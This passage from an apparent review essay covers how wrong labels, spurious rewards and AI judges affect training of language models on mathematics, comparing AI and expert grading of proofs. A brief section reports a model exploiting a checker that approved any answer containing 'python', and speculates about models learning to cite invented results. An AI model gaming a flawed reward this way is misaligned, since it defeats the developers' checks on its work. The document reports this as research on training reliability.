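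| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% | 29% |
| Command-R-2024-08 | 87.7% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Command-R-2024-03 | 91.3% | 62.6% | 15% |

The best and worst students' scores differed by 30 points, although their teachers got final answers wrong at almost the same rate. On four of the five tests, full solutions from the worst teacher were less useful than solutions to subproblems. Hard problems are therefore better training material only if the teacher gets most of the steps right.

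The link between faulty steps and student scores is strong but is based on only five teachers. GPT-3.5-turbo made fewer faulty steps than Command-R-2024-08, but its student scored lower on MATH. The step error rates come from a manual check of only 60 wrong solutions per teacher. The teachers may also differ in other ways, such as how fully they explain each step. For future work, He and colleagues suggest a cleaner test that adds faulty steps to one teacher's solutions and leaves everything else the same.

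Faulty steps also can't explain why training on hard problems worked better than training on subproblems, because the hard solutions had about five times the share of faulty steps. When 90% of the hard solutions have wrong answers and the step error rate matches GPT-4o-mini's, about 10% of all their steps are faulty. Wrong subproblem solutions averaged 1.14 faulty steps out of about 6, so when 10% of the answers are wrong, about 2% of all steps are faulty. The hard solutions may have worked better because they contained more material, roughly 550,000 steps compared with 400,000. They also showed how to combine the parts of a problem, which the tests required and the subproblems left out.

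Training on both hard solutions and subproblems helped a little. Each of the seven mixtures that He and colleagues tried raised the average score over the five tests, by between 0.6 and 2.4 points. For example, hard solutions with 50% wrong answers gave an average of 35.4%, and adding subproblems with 10% wrong answers raised it to 36.0%. Going through the hard solutions twice as often instead gave 33.0%, and adding reworded copies of them gave 34.6%.

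The effect varied by test. When He and colleagues added subproblems to hard solutions with 80% wrong answers, one mixture raised the score on SAT questions from 58.2% to 66.8% but lowered it on the Chinese exam from 40.7% to 37.3%. Most of the SAT gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 61.0% for what appears to be the same mixture. Adding subproblems also did not make up for a poor teacher model, as the student model of Command-R-2024-03 reached only 24.6% on MATH with them.

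### Would human errors do the same?

These results are encouraging for a developer who can't find labellers who get every answer right, but no human wrote the wrong solutions in this experiment. A capable AI model's wrong solution often contains a single bad step in an otherwise sound argument. Someone who hasn't used the subject for ten years might choose a method that can't work, which would make most of the later steps useless. He and colleagues did not measure step error rates for people, so it is unclear whether training on a rusty mathematician's solutions would give results closer to those from GPT-4o-mini's solutions or Command-R-2024-03's.

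Some of the "wrong" solutions were also right. When He and colleagues checked 60 supposedly incorrect solutions to hard problems, only 54 met their criteria, and most of the other six had correct reasoning and a correct answer. Because the sample was small, the share failing the criteria could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Keeping only problems that an AI had got wrong at least once probably made this worse, because such problems are more likely to have a wrong answer key. The entry rule for Humanity's Last Exam had the same effect. The data with "100%" wrong answers may therefore have contained several thousand correct solutions.

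The paper is also inconsistent about which model wrote the wrong solutions to hard problems. It names GPT-4o when describing the method but GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, in the later analysis. If GPT-4o wrote the solutions, the 11.7% step error rate may not apply to the main experiment.

The experiment covers only training by imitation, in which a model can still learn from the correct steps of a wrong solution. In reinforcement learning, a model can be rewarded for matching an answer key, which has no steps to learn from. If the key lists 7 and the correct answer is 8, the model learns nothing useful from the 7. Wrong labels should therefore do more harm there, but the first experiments seemed to show the opposite.

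### Rewards for wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones and tested the model on MATH-500, which has 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

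| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, and its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with false rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its solutions. Simply making it start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked a similarly useful habit, mostly gained nothing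 from false rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of the coin toss to a limit in the training algorithm on how far each update can change the probability of a word. This limit slightly favours words to which the model already gives a high probability. When they removed it, the model's score rose or fell by chance. They explain the effect of wrong answers differently, suggesting that many were close to the correct ones, so the rewards often went to largely sound reasoning.

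Some of the gain may have come from memorized problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but never did so on problems from a newer test. It had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in its original training. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding every answer except the correct one quickly ruined its performance.

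In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too, so memory isn't the whole explanation. They used OLMo-2, whose developers published copies saved at many points during its original training. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but only a little with random ones. Copies from the final stage, when the training data included more high-quality and task-focused text, sometimes improved greatly with random rewards as well.

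In one test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Because the model that improved had neither real questions nor a meaningful reward, it can only have become better at using what it already knew.

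Random rewards usually help much less than they do in the best run. In another experiment, the best of 16 runs raised a model's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer would need problems with correct answers to identify the successful run, so training with random rewards still requires reliable labels.

### When wrong labels teach errors

The supposedly wrong answers in *Spurious Rewards* also included some correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. The original key sometimes listed only one of several valid answers, and the checking program sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer in a different form. Using GPT-5 and manual checks, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

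A model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers. It scored about the same as a model rewarded for any boxed answer. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the average score across several tests was 1.5 points lower. Training on random whole numbers as answers left the model worse than before training.

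Two further measurements suggest that the wrong answers taught the model something harmful. The wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so it already tended to produce them, and it received 149% more reward on them than on correct answers. After training, the model did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points worse with several. Training apparently strengthened some useful habits, which helped on the first attempt, but also made the model less likely to try other approaches that would have worked.

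Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases that people have translated into SQL, a database query language. They found and corrected errors in 372 (62%). Large models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version than on the original. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not consistently help.

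This experiment is the closest of these to the labelling of difficult technical material, because people made the errors in the course of real work. But it covers only one kind of task, and its error rate is far above the roughly 5% that Dekoninck and colleagues estimated for olympiad-level judges. Other human labels may have error rates closer to the one in this experiment. Lightman and colleagues published no error rate for PRM800K, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong.

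Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory of random noise predicts. But tolerance for these errors depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

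Consistent errors can do far more damage. In a controlled test on simple tasks, a checker approved any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker wrongly approved such answers only half the time, the model did not exploit the error.

If most human labellers approved any proof that cites a "well-known result", a model that sometimes invents such results could learn from their labels to do so more often.

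Wrong labels seem to do little harm, and can even help, when the model already has the skill being trained and the errors don't consistently favour a particular bad answer. Training then mainly strengthens habits the model already had. If the model lacks the skill, as the early copies of OLMo-2 did, any improvement has to come from the labels. Models are more likely to lack the skill for research-level mathematics than for school problems, and correct labels are hardest to get at that level, so the reassuring results with random rewards are a poor guide to it.

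### Learning which labellers to trust

Instead of tolerating errors, a developer can try to find out during training who makes them. The usual procedure is to combine the labels first, by majority vote or the Dawid–Skene method, and then to train on the result. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do both at once. Their method treats each label as a mixture of the student's own prediction and a random guess:

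P(label) = β × P_student(label) + (1 − β) / K

Here K is the number of possible labels and β, between 0 and 1, is the labeller's expertise. If there are two possible labels and the student gives one a probability of 1, a labeller with a β of 0.8 will choose that label 90% of the time. Training adjusts the student and every labeller's β together, so labels from people with a low β have little influence. Each label is compared with the student's prediction, so the method works even when each item has only one label and a vote is impossible.

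One test used crowdworkers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, the model was 84.7% accurate after ordinary training and 92.4% accurate with REALM. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for majority voting. Training on reference labels gave 96.3%. These gains are probably larger than a typical project would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the 150 best and 150 worst labellers. On emotion labels from similarly reliable trained raters, REALM made almost no difference.

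In a simulation with two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, three labellers each labelled a different third of the questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so 63% of all labels were wrong. Ordinary training on these labels produced a model that was right 26.3% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained with REALM was right 76.5% of the time, almost as often as one trained on correct labels (77.8%).

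The labels alone don't show that the minority is right, so the student model, a version of Google's Flan-T5, had probably already learned enough about everyday objects to favour the accurate labeller. The smallest version of Flan-T5 scored about 52% with REALM and 53% even with correct labels, so it had little of this knowledge.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM only on fairly small models of up to 780 million parameters, and on tasks with a fixed list of labels. REALM could in principle handle verdicts on proofs or steps, but not written solutions. It is also weakest on two-option verdicts, because a random guess is right half the time, which makes guessing harder to tell from expertise. In the simulation above, it ranked the labellers correctly but gave the accurate one a β of only 0.28.

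Like GLAD, REALM can't represent a flaw that misleads most competent readers. If most labellers miss a subtle error in a proof, the student may well miss it too, and REALM would then lower its estimate of the one expert who noticed it. REALM also gives each labeller a single β for a whole task, even if they are strong in algebra and weak in geometry.

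## AI judges compared with human experts

REALM uses a model's own predictions to decide which labellers to trust. This only works if the model's labels are good, which researchers usually test by comparing them with experts' labels on the same items. They have done this for specialist documents and mathematical proofs, mostly treating the experts as correct.

### Finance, law and biomedicine

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave four models the written guidelines for six labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time on average, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (64.9%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (63.9%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (56.7%).

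A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated five of the six tasks with 200 items each, dropping AP-Relation, which links a patient's diagnosis to the treatment plan. The study kept GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro and added Gemini 2.0 Flash and two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

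| Task | Possible labels | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two names in a financial report (REFinD) | 22 | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Stance of a sentence on monetary policy (FOMC) | 3 | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| Type of contract clause (CUAD) | 32 | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Function of a passage in a legal decision (FoDS) | 7 | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Part of a COVID-19 abstract, such as method or finding (CODA-19) | 5 | 74.0% | 84.5% |

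Both papers conclude that models could not directly replace experts. But both papers count the experts' labels as 100% correct, and no other expert labelled the items using the same guidelines. A second lawyer might also have disagreed with many of the labels for legal decisions. All six models scored between 43% and 47% on the legal decisions, although they came from three companies and differed in ability. The models may all have lacked the same legal knowledge, or the guidelines may not have explained how the original labellers separated the categories.

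Newer models have done better on other specialist tasks. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three AI graders judged whether answers to clinical questions met each criterion on an expert's rubric, and agreed with the expert on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 criteria. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and the paper recommends leaving the final decision to an expert. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could appraise research on microbes and cancer well enough for systematic reviews, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes misread technical terms. Neither study used the earlier datasets, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

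### Texts that divide experts

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, such as whether a passage concerns fiscal policy, and labelled 100 texts for each. The three, all doctoral students in political science, worked independently and followed the same instructions as 13 language models. They did not treat any label as correct.

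The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for more than two labellers. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and, excluding the oldest model, 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models. The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

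Nakamura and colleagues then recruited five experts with doctorates and relevant research experience, two for a task on climate security and three for one on fiscal policy. Each expert labelled 10 texts on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. With two equally common labels, guessing would produce 50% agreement.

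Each half has only about 40 comparisons between experts, but the drop is large and suggests that expertise did not resolve most of the difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguous texts and instructions. They have some direct evidence, because rewriting the instructions for one task raised alpha between people from about 0.27 to 0.64.

They conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence when a model disagrees. For proofs, this conclusion holds when mathematicians apply different standards, but not when one of them has overlooked a false step. In both cases, developers can use disagreement among models to decide where to spend expert time, although it won't reveal a flaw that every model misses.

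### Average grades and single proofs

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), human experts graded solutions by 14 models to the 60 olympiad-style proof problems of IMO-ProofBench. An automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same 840 solutions from 0 to 7, using a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. The models' average human and automatic grades had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

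Each of these correlations is calculated from 14 pairs of averages, so errors on single proofs can cancel out. If the grader gives one proof three points too many and another three too few, the model's average doesn't change. The correlation can also stay high because the models' true averages are far apart, ranging from 12% to 89% of the available points on the basic problems. If every proof deserved either 0 or 7 and the grader reversed a random 10% of the grades, the correlation would still be about 0.96. Reversing 20% would lower it only to about 0.89.

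A few extreme models can also raise a correlation. On the advanced problems, the best model scored 65.7%, the second best 37.6% and most of the others below 21%, so any grader that recognised the best model's lead would correlate fairly well with the experts. A constant bias doesn't lower a correlation, so a grader that gave every answer one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

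The averages are good enough to rank models, but a training label applies to one proof. In a separate test, IMO-GradingBench, models sorted 1,000 individual solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the same category as the experts 54.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The lower agreement isn't entirely due to grading solutions individually, because the models also had no reference solutions or guidelines in this test. Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader alongside human checks when individual grades matter, because it sometimes missed major logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional proofs.

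Short answers cause much less trouble. A similar grader that compared final answers with a key agreed with people on 791 of 800 solutions.

### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of single proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. The experts had at least taken doctoral courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and graded only problems in their own fields. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Each proof received about 45 minutes of grading across all its graders, half the time a single labeller in *Hard2Verify* spent on an olympiad solution.

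A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed small gaps in the explanation. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the seven AI judges passed between 72.2% and 90.2%.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed nearly 40% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts on about 82% of proofs, and that about one in six of the proofs it passed were flawed. Its scores on single proofs correlated with the experts' at 0.69, well below the 0.96 for averages on IMO-ProofBench.

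Some of this gap may come from different standards. The experts' rubric let proofs skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. But Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the main derivation. If some of those proofs were logically complete, the AI judges were right to pass them under that rubric.

The direction of the judges' errors varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts, perhaps because they deducted points for omitting routine steps. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without a derivation, slightly lowered its correlation with the experts, from 0.69 to 0.67.

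AI judges can find an error but misjudge how much it matters. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes students' solutions in which a judge named the key mistake but gave too many points. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the AI often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the teaching assistants did. On one part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 93.3% of solutions, but the AI agreed with each group on only 33.3%. When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error.

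Human experts also disagree about graduate-level proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, agreement between two experts had a kappa of 0.52 to 0.57. The AI judge's kappa with three experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so it agreed with them about as much as the two experts agreed with each other.

There is less evidence for research-level mathematics. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that an AI judge had passed. They accepted 67% to 83%, depending on which model wrote the proofs. This range is similar to the result for GPT-5.2 Pro's approvals, but each model's figure is based on only 10 to 20 proofs. The mathematicians did not review rejected proofs in this way, so the study doesn't show how many sound proofs the judge rejected.

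*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that approvals were more reliable when several AI verdicts had to be unanimous, but that a majority vote recognised more of the sound proofs. The best cheap judges with openly available weights did as well as leading models on pass/fail verdicts, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

### The limit set by human error

All of these scores depend on the reference labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is always right will agree with only 95% of them. A judge that is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the labellers, agrees with the labels when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%). Its measured accuracy is therefore 90.5%, although its true accuracy is 95%.

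For yes/no labels with independent errors, let h be the error rate of the reference labels and a the judge's true error rate. The judge's measured accuracy S is

S = (1 − a)(1 − h) + ah

and solving for a gives

a = (1 − h − S) / (1 − 2h)

| Wrong reference labels | Perfect judge scores | Judge with 5% error scores | Judge with 10% error scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% |
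| 10% | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 25% | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |

Label errors also shrink the measured differences between judges. With clean labels, the perfect judge scores ten points higher than the one with 10% error, but when a quarter of the labels are wrong, it scores only five points higher.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5 judged 89.3% of 292 test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus correctly in a single attempt, and 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. Two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, and each judge's estimated accuracy is about 95%. The researchers' claim that GPT-5 performs on par with people compares the model's accuracy with the human agreement rate instead of human accuracy.

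The two figures are still roughly comparable, because each measures how often one fallible judge agrees with another. With h = 5%, GPT-5's 90.8% agreement implies a true error rate of about 4.7%, almost the same as the human estimate. The sample is small, so GPT-5's score has a margin of error of 3.3 points either way. This sampling error alone means its true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

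How the test labels were made adds more uncertainty. Each came from one or two judges, and since only about 10% of the corpus was graded twice, most probably rest on one person's verdict. The human figure also comes from double-graded proofs across the corpus, not from the test proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this a minor issue because they drew the test proofs uniformly from the corpus. However, 36% of the test proofs are correct, compared with 43% of the corpus, so the two sets differ somewhat.

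Mistakes that GPT-5 shares with the human judges matter more. For many of the proofs, the judges saw a list of possible gaps written by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. If GPT-5 tends to miss the same gaps as o4-mini, its verdicts will match some of the wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5 makes the same mistake on half of them, its true error rate is 9.2%, about twice the estimate that assumes its mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes.

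The human judges may also share mistakes. If so, the true share of wrong labels could be 11% instead of 5%, and a perfect judge would score only 89%. GPT-5's 90.8% would be above that, which is possible only if it repeats some of the human judges' mistakes. A score close to a perfect judge's can therefore come from high accuracy or from repeating those mistakes.

GPT-5's majority verdict matched the human label on 84.0% of 560 solutions to undergraduate problems from the Putnam competition. This agreement rate doesn't show whether the model or the human judges made more mistakes.

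Random label errors can't explain the whole gap in *QEDBench*. If 5% of the experts' final verdicts were wrong at random, about 11% of the proofs they failed would be sound. A perfect judge would pass those proofs and so appear to pass 11% of flawed ones, compared with 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Only a much higher rate of label errors or a consistent difference in standards could explain the rest.

### Settling disputes

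A third expert can settle disputes between an AI judge and a human label, just as a third expert in *QEDBench* ruled on disagreements between the first two experts. On the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5's majority verdict differs from the human label on about 27 of the 292 test proofs. If GPT-5 and the human labels are each wrong on about 5% of proofs, independently of each other, the label is wrong in about half of these disagreements. A third expert who spent 90 minutes on each proof could review all 27 in about 40 hours.

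The third expert shouldn't know which verdict came from the model. They should also review some proofs on which the model and the label agree. Correcting only the disputed labels can raise the model's score but never lower it, and leaves any mistakes they share uncorrected. In this example, the score would rise to nearly 96% even if the model and the labellers had missed many of the same flaws.

Disputed items also tend to be hard, so another opinion may be less reliable than usual. The experts in Nakamura and colleagues' study reached only 60% agreement, which is a reason for caution, although their texts were political. An expert's ruling on a proof is more convincing when it includes a counterexample to the faulty step or the argument that fills the supposed gap, because others can then check it.

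Planting errors in correct proofs avoids some of these disputes, since the researchers know where they put the errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They produced 48 solutions by introducing errors that should lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded each solution from 0 to 7.

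The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76. All 14 models in the main comparison stayed below 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. Of four models examined more closely with a standard grading prompt, three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, even though they had the correct solution.

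A proof with a planted error is known to be flawed, but people still have to decide how many points to deduct. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the errors models make naturally. A test that uses them needs correct proofs too, preferably ones that use different methods from the reference solution, to measure how often a judge rejects sound work.

Formal proof can settle whether an argument is valid without another opinion. Someone translates the argument into a language such as Lean, and a computer checks it. If the translation states the same theorem and follows the same argument, a successful check shows that an expert who rejected the argument as invalid was wrong. A failed attempt is less informative, because the translator may not have found a way to express a sound step. The translator can also repair a gap without mentioning it, in which case the check validates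 a better proof than the disputed one. Similarly, Axiom Math's computer-checked proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem takes a different route from the faulty 1986 proof, so it doesn't show that the 1986 argument was valid.

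## Training on labels made by AI systems and automatic checks

AI labels cost so much less than expert labels that a developer can afford far more of them. Developers began to train on them before AI judges were any good at mathematics. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a language model choose which of two answers followed them better. The model's choices replaced human comparisons about harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google reported that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI comparisons about as much as summaries from a model trained on human comparisons.

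Judging a summary is easy for most people and was already fairly easy for those models, but judging a proof is harder. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs in *QEDBench*, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn that those flaws are acceptable. Methods for hard material therefore add something to the judge's opinion, such as a known final answer, expert scores, a written rubric or a program that checks formal proofs.

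### Labelling a step by where it leads

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step of a solution by testing whether it can lead to the right answer, without judging the step itself. For a problem with a known answer, a language model continues the solution several times from that step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The simpler hard label counts a step as correct if at least one continuation does.

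A faulty step can score well this way. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution calls the squares x² and y², writes (x + y)(x − y) = 133, and then wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak model continued with x = 11.5 and y = 1.5 and got the wrong answer. A strong model rejected 11.5 because it is not a whole number, went back to the correct factors, 19 and 7, and reached the correct answer, 205. If three out of eight continuations recover like this, the faulty step gets a soft score of 0.375 and a hard label of "correct".

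The opposite error happens when a step is right but the rest of the problem is too hard for the model that continues it. The hard label depends only on how often continuations succeed:

| Chance that one continuation reaches the right answer | Step counts as correct, 4 continuations | Step counts as correct, 8 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% |

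If a model can finish an olympiad problem from a correct step only 2% of the time, that step will usually get the label "wrong". A strong model can also recover from a faulty step, and if it does so 30% of the time, the step will usually get the label "correct". Sampling more continuations makes the label "correct" more likely in both cases. When Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. Those steps came from grade-school problems, where a model can usually reach the right answer from a correct step.

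The labels were good enough to help in training. Rewarding each step raised the MATH score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%. With a reward model trained only on final answers, the score rose to 31.3%. Labelling a 13-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 104 continuations. That is a lot of computing, but Wang, Li and colleagues say it costs much less than human labelling.

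### Continuations, AI judges and people compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained process reward models on three kinds of step label. One set came from continuations, one from an AI judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and one from the people who labelled PRM800K. The researchers tested the trained models on *ProcessBench*, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none.

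| Source of labels | Solutions in training | First error found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions recognised, Omni-MATH | Average score, all four sets | Right answer picked from eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The average score is an F1 score, which is high only if a model both finds errors and recognises sound solutions. Human labels gave the best average from the least data, although they covered only school competition problems. Continuation labels were the best of the three on grade-school problems (74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels), but on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, the model trained on them rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. This is probably because the model that continued the solutions could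 rarely finish such problems, which meant that many correct steps were labelled "wrong".

This test may have favoured the human labels, because people also made its reference labels and may have made some of the same mistakes. The training solutions also differed, so the source of the labels doesn't explain the whole gap.

In the last column, which counts only final answers, the order is reversed, and none of the three models beat a majority vote among the eight solutions (66.2%). This measure does not penalize a reward model for approving a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on such solutions, one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of them on average, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. The earlier claim in *Math-Shepherd* that automatic labels beat PRM800K was based on final-answer accuracy,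 so it does not show that automatic labels are better at identifying bad steps.

Some newer methods still use the final answer to label the steps. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, save computing time by labelling every step as correct whenever the final answer is right. They used this shortcut on MATH problems, where the experts in *ProcessBench* found an error in 18.8% of solutions with the right answer. On Omni-MATH, the same shortcut would label an incorrect step as correct in about half of such solutions.

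### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then kept only solutions where the continuations and the AI judge placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it performed about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. They applied the same filter to solutions to roughly 500,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for the same starting model trained on PRM800K.

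The student also outscored its teacher, the judge, which scored only 61.2 when it graded the test solutions directly. This is some evidence against the idea that a student must inherit its teacher's mistakes. One of the two methods depends on the answer key and the other on reading the argument, so they fail for different reasons, and the filter can remove many errors that either would have passed on. A better judge may make the procedure unnecessary, though, since OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without this training.

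The *Athena* study labelled solution steps by having a weak and a strong model each continue the solutions. Measured against human labels for 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak model's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong model's 83.4%. Where the two agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 69% of steps and be right on 94.7% of those, so the measured figure is close to the best one could expect from independent labellers. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that about 5,000 filtered examples were enough for strong results, and that labelling them took one forty-fifth of the computing time needed for 300,000 unfiltered examples.

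But the filter can't remove a mistake that both methods make, and it probably discards many of the hardest solutions. It also needs a final answer to check the continuations against. An AI judge can label steps without one. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used such a judge on questions that require several web-style searches. The judge marked each search and each inference as sound or not, even if the final answer was right. Leaving these labels out slightly lowered the share of exactly correct answers, from 34.5% to 32.7%. The questions were about facts from Wikipedia, which a judge can compare with the retrieved text, but it has no such text to consult when checking a proof.

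### Training a grader for proofs

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from expert labels on proofs and reduced the experts' role in stages:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write and revise proofs. Experts scored a random sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
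2. They trained a verifier to write a critique of a proof and then a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance from the expert's score, so a verifier that gave 0.5 where the expert had given 0 earned half the reward.
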